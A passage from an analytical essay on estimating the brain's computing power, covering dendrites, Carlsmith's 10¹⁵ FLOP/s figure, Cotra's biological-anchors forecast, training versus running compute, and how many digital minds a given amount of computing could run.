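If dendrites matter mainly for learning, as some of the recordings suggest, the computing power they add depends on how often they change synapses. Suppose that a neuron has one plateau potential per minute, and that a computer simulating it adjusts all 10,000 synapses after each plateau, using five operations per synapse. This takes about 830 FLOP/s per neuron, less than a tenth of the 10,000 FLOP/s needed to add up its synaptic inputs. The computer would also need to keep a fading record of each synapse's recent activity, but it could update that record whenever a spike arrived, using a few more operations per spike.

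This agrees with a more general argument in Carlsmith's report that rare or slow changes probably add little to the total, even if each one takes many operations. Training by backpropagation takes only about two or three times as much computation as running the network forwards. A learning rule that had to track chemical changes at every synapse each millisecond could take much more.

### Simulating a brain and matching its abilities

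The imitation totals are estimates of the computing power needed to reproduce the behaviour of every neuron, whereas Carlsmith asks how much would be enough to perform the same tasks as the brain. He argues that no single number of FLOP/s is "equivalent" to the brain unless we specify whether the computer must also work like a brain, and how closely.

His comparison with a computer chip shows how far apart the two answers can be. A V100 graphics processor has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ clock ticks per second. A neuroscientist who knew nothing about chips might assume one operation per transistor per tick and conclude that matching the chip takes 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip delivers about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The brain may not be similar, but counting parts can greatly overestimate the computing power needed if the useful computation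 takes place at a higher level.

In local networks of thousands of neurons, recorded activity often varies along only about ten independent dimensions, according to work that Carlsmith cites. If only those dimensions matter, a model of the network might need fewer operations than one addition per spike, whatever happens inside the dendrites. But the network may be capable of more varied activity than it shows during a simple task.

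Language models provide a more direct comparison. A model that used 100 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), with two operations per parameter, would need 10¹³ FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens per second. That is a hundredth of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith considers probably enough to match the brain. For tasks that such a model performs as well as a person, the brain-based figure is clearly not a minimum. This comparison covers only part of what the brain does, since the brain also controls a body and interprets what the eyes see.

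Matching the brain also requires memory, which FLOP/s do not measure. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses would fill the memory of 3,000 to 33,000 V100 processors, at about 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes each. Recording which of 40 branches each synapse sits on could take up to 5.3 more bits per synapse. That is about as much as the information held in a synapse's strength, which Bartol and colleagues estimate to be at least 4.7 bits. Dendrites could therefore noticeably increase the memory needed even where they hardly change the number of operations.

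### From running a system to training it

A computer powerful enough to run a system may be far too weak to train it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image network that takes about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. His report estimates only the computing power needed to run a system with the brain's abilities.

His colleague Ajeya Cotra used such figures in a 2020 forecast based on what she called biological anchors. She used quantities from biology, such as the brain's computing power, to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and then when that much would become affordable. Cotra started from about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. Her central guess for the AI system was about ten times higher, at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, because she expected engineers' designs to be less efficient than evolution's.

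Carlsmith considers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s more likely than not enough to match the brain, and thinks the requirement is unlikely to exceed 10²¹. The range he finds most plausible is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, with 10¹⁵ in the middle. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) misreads him as finding that the brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10²¹ FLOP/s, which would put Cotra's starting value at the bottom of his range.

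The effect of dendrites on such a forecast depends on how training compute grows with the size of the system. One simple approach estimates training compute by multiplying the brain's computing power by the length of a childhood and youth. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so 10¹⁵ FLOP/s gives 10²⁴ operations. If 40 subunits per neuron raised the computing power needed to run the system 40-fold, training compute would also rise 40-fold. But if a larger system also needs proportionally more training data, training compute grows with the square of the system's size and would rise 1,600-fold.

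These factors look less dramatic when expressed as delays to the forecast. If the computation available for training grows fourfold every year, a 40-fold increase takes 2.7 years and a 1,600-fold increase takes 5.3. Replacing each neuron with the convolutional network of Beniaguev and colleagues would multiply the computation needed to run the model by 2 million and delay the forecast by 10 or 21 years. However, the 2 million-fold figure is also the least justified as an estimate of what the brain's abilities require.

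The mistaken total of 10¹⁷ in the online discussion was only ten times Cotra's central guess, so exact imitation seemed to make little difference to her forecast. The corrected totals make a large difference, but they do not show that her guess was too low, because she was estimating how large an artificial system would have to be to do work comparable to a brain's. Such a system need not copy any neuron.

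### How much weight the estimates deserve now

In 2020, AI systems were still far from human performance on many important tasks, so the brain was one of the few guides to how much computation such performance might take. Forecasters in 2025 and 2026 can instead extrapolate the measured progress of AI systems on the tasks they care about. This kind of forecast doesn't use the number of artificial units per neuron, so it would not change if every pyramidal neuron turned out to be worth 1,000 units.

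Brain-based estimates therefore deserve little weight in forecasts of when AI will acquire a particular skill. They can still serve as a rough check on forecasts for abilities that no AI system has yet approached. But these estimates span several orders of magnitude because researchers disagree about time steps and the necessary level of detail, which limits how much they can rule out.

Estimates of the brain's computing power matter more where researchers have no trend to extrapolate. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), which asks how many digital minds future computers could run, adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s as the computing power needed for brain-like competence in a system that works in a brain-like way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses its figure of 10¹⁶ only as a unit for describing large amounts of computing power, and does not claim that a computer of that speed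 would reproduce a human mind.

The number of digital minds that a given amount of computing power could run depends on how dendrites are modeled. Computers totaling 10²¹ FLOP/s could run a million minds if each needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. They could run about 25,000 if each mind required updating 40 branches per neuron every millisecond. If each required a convolutional network copy of every neuron, they could run only one mind, at half speed.
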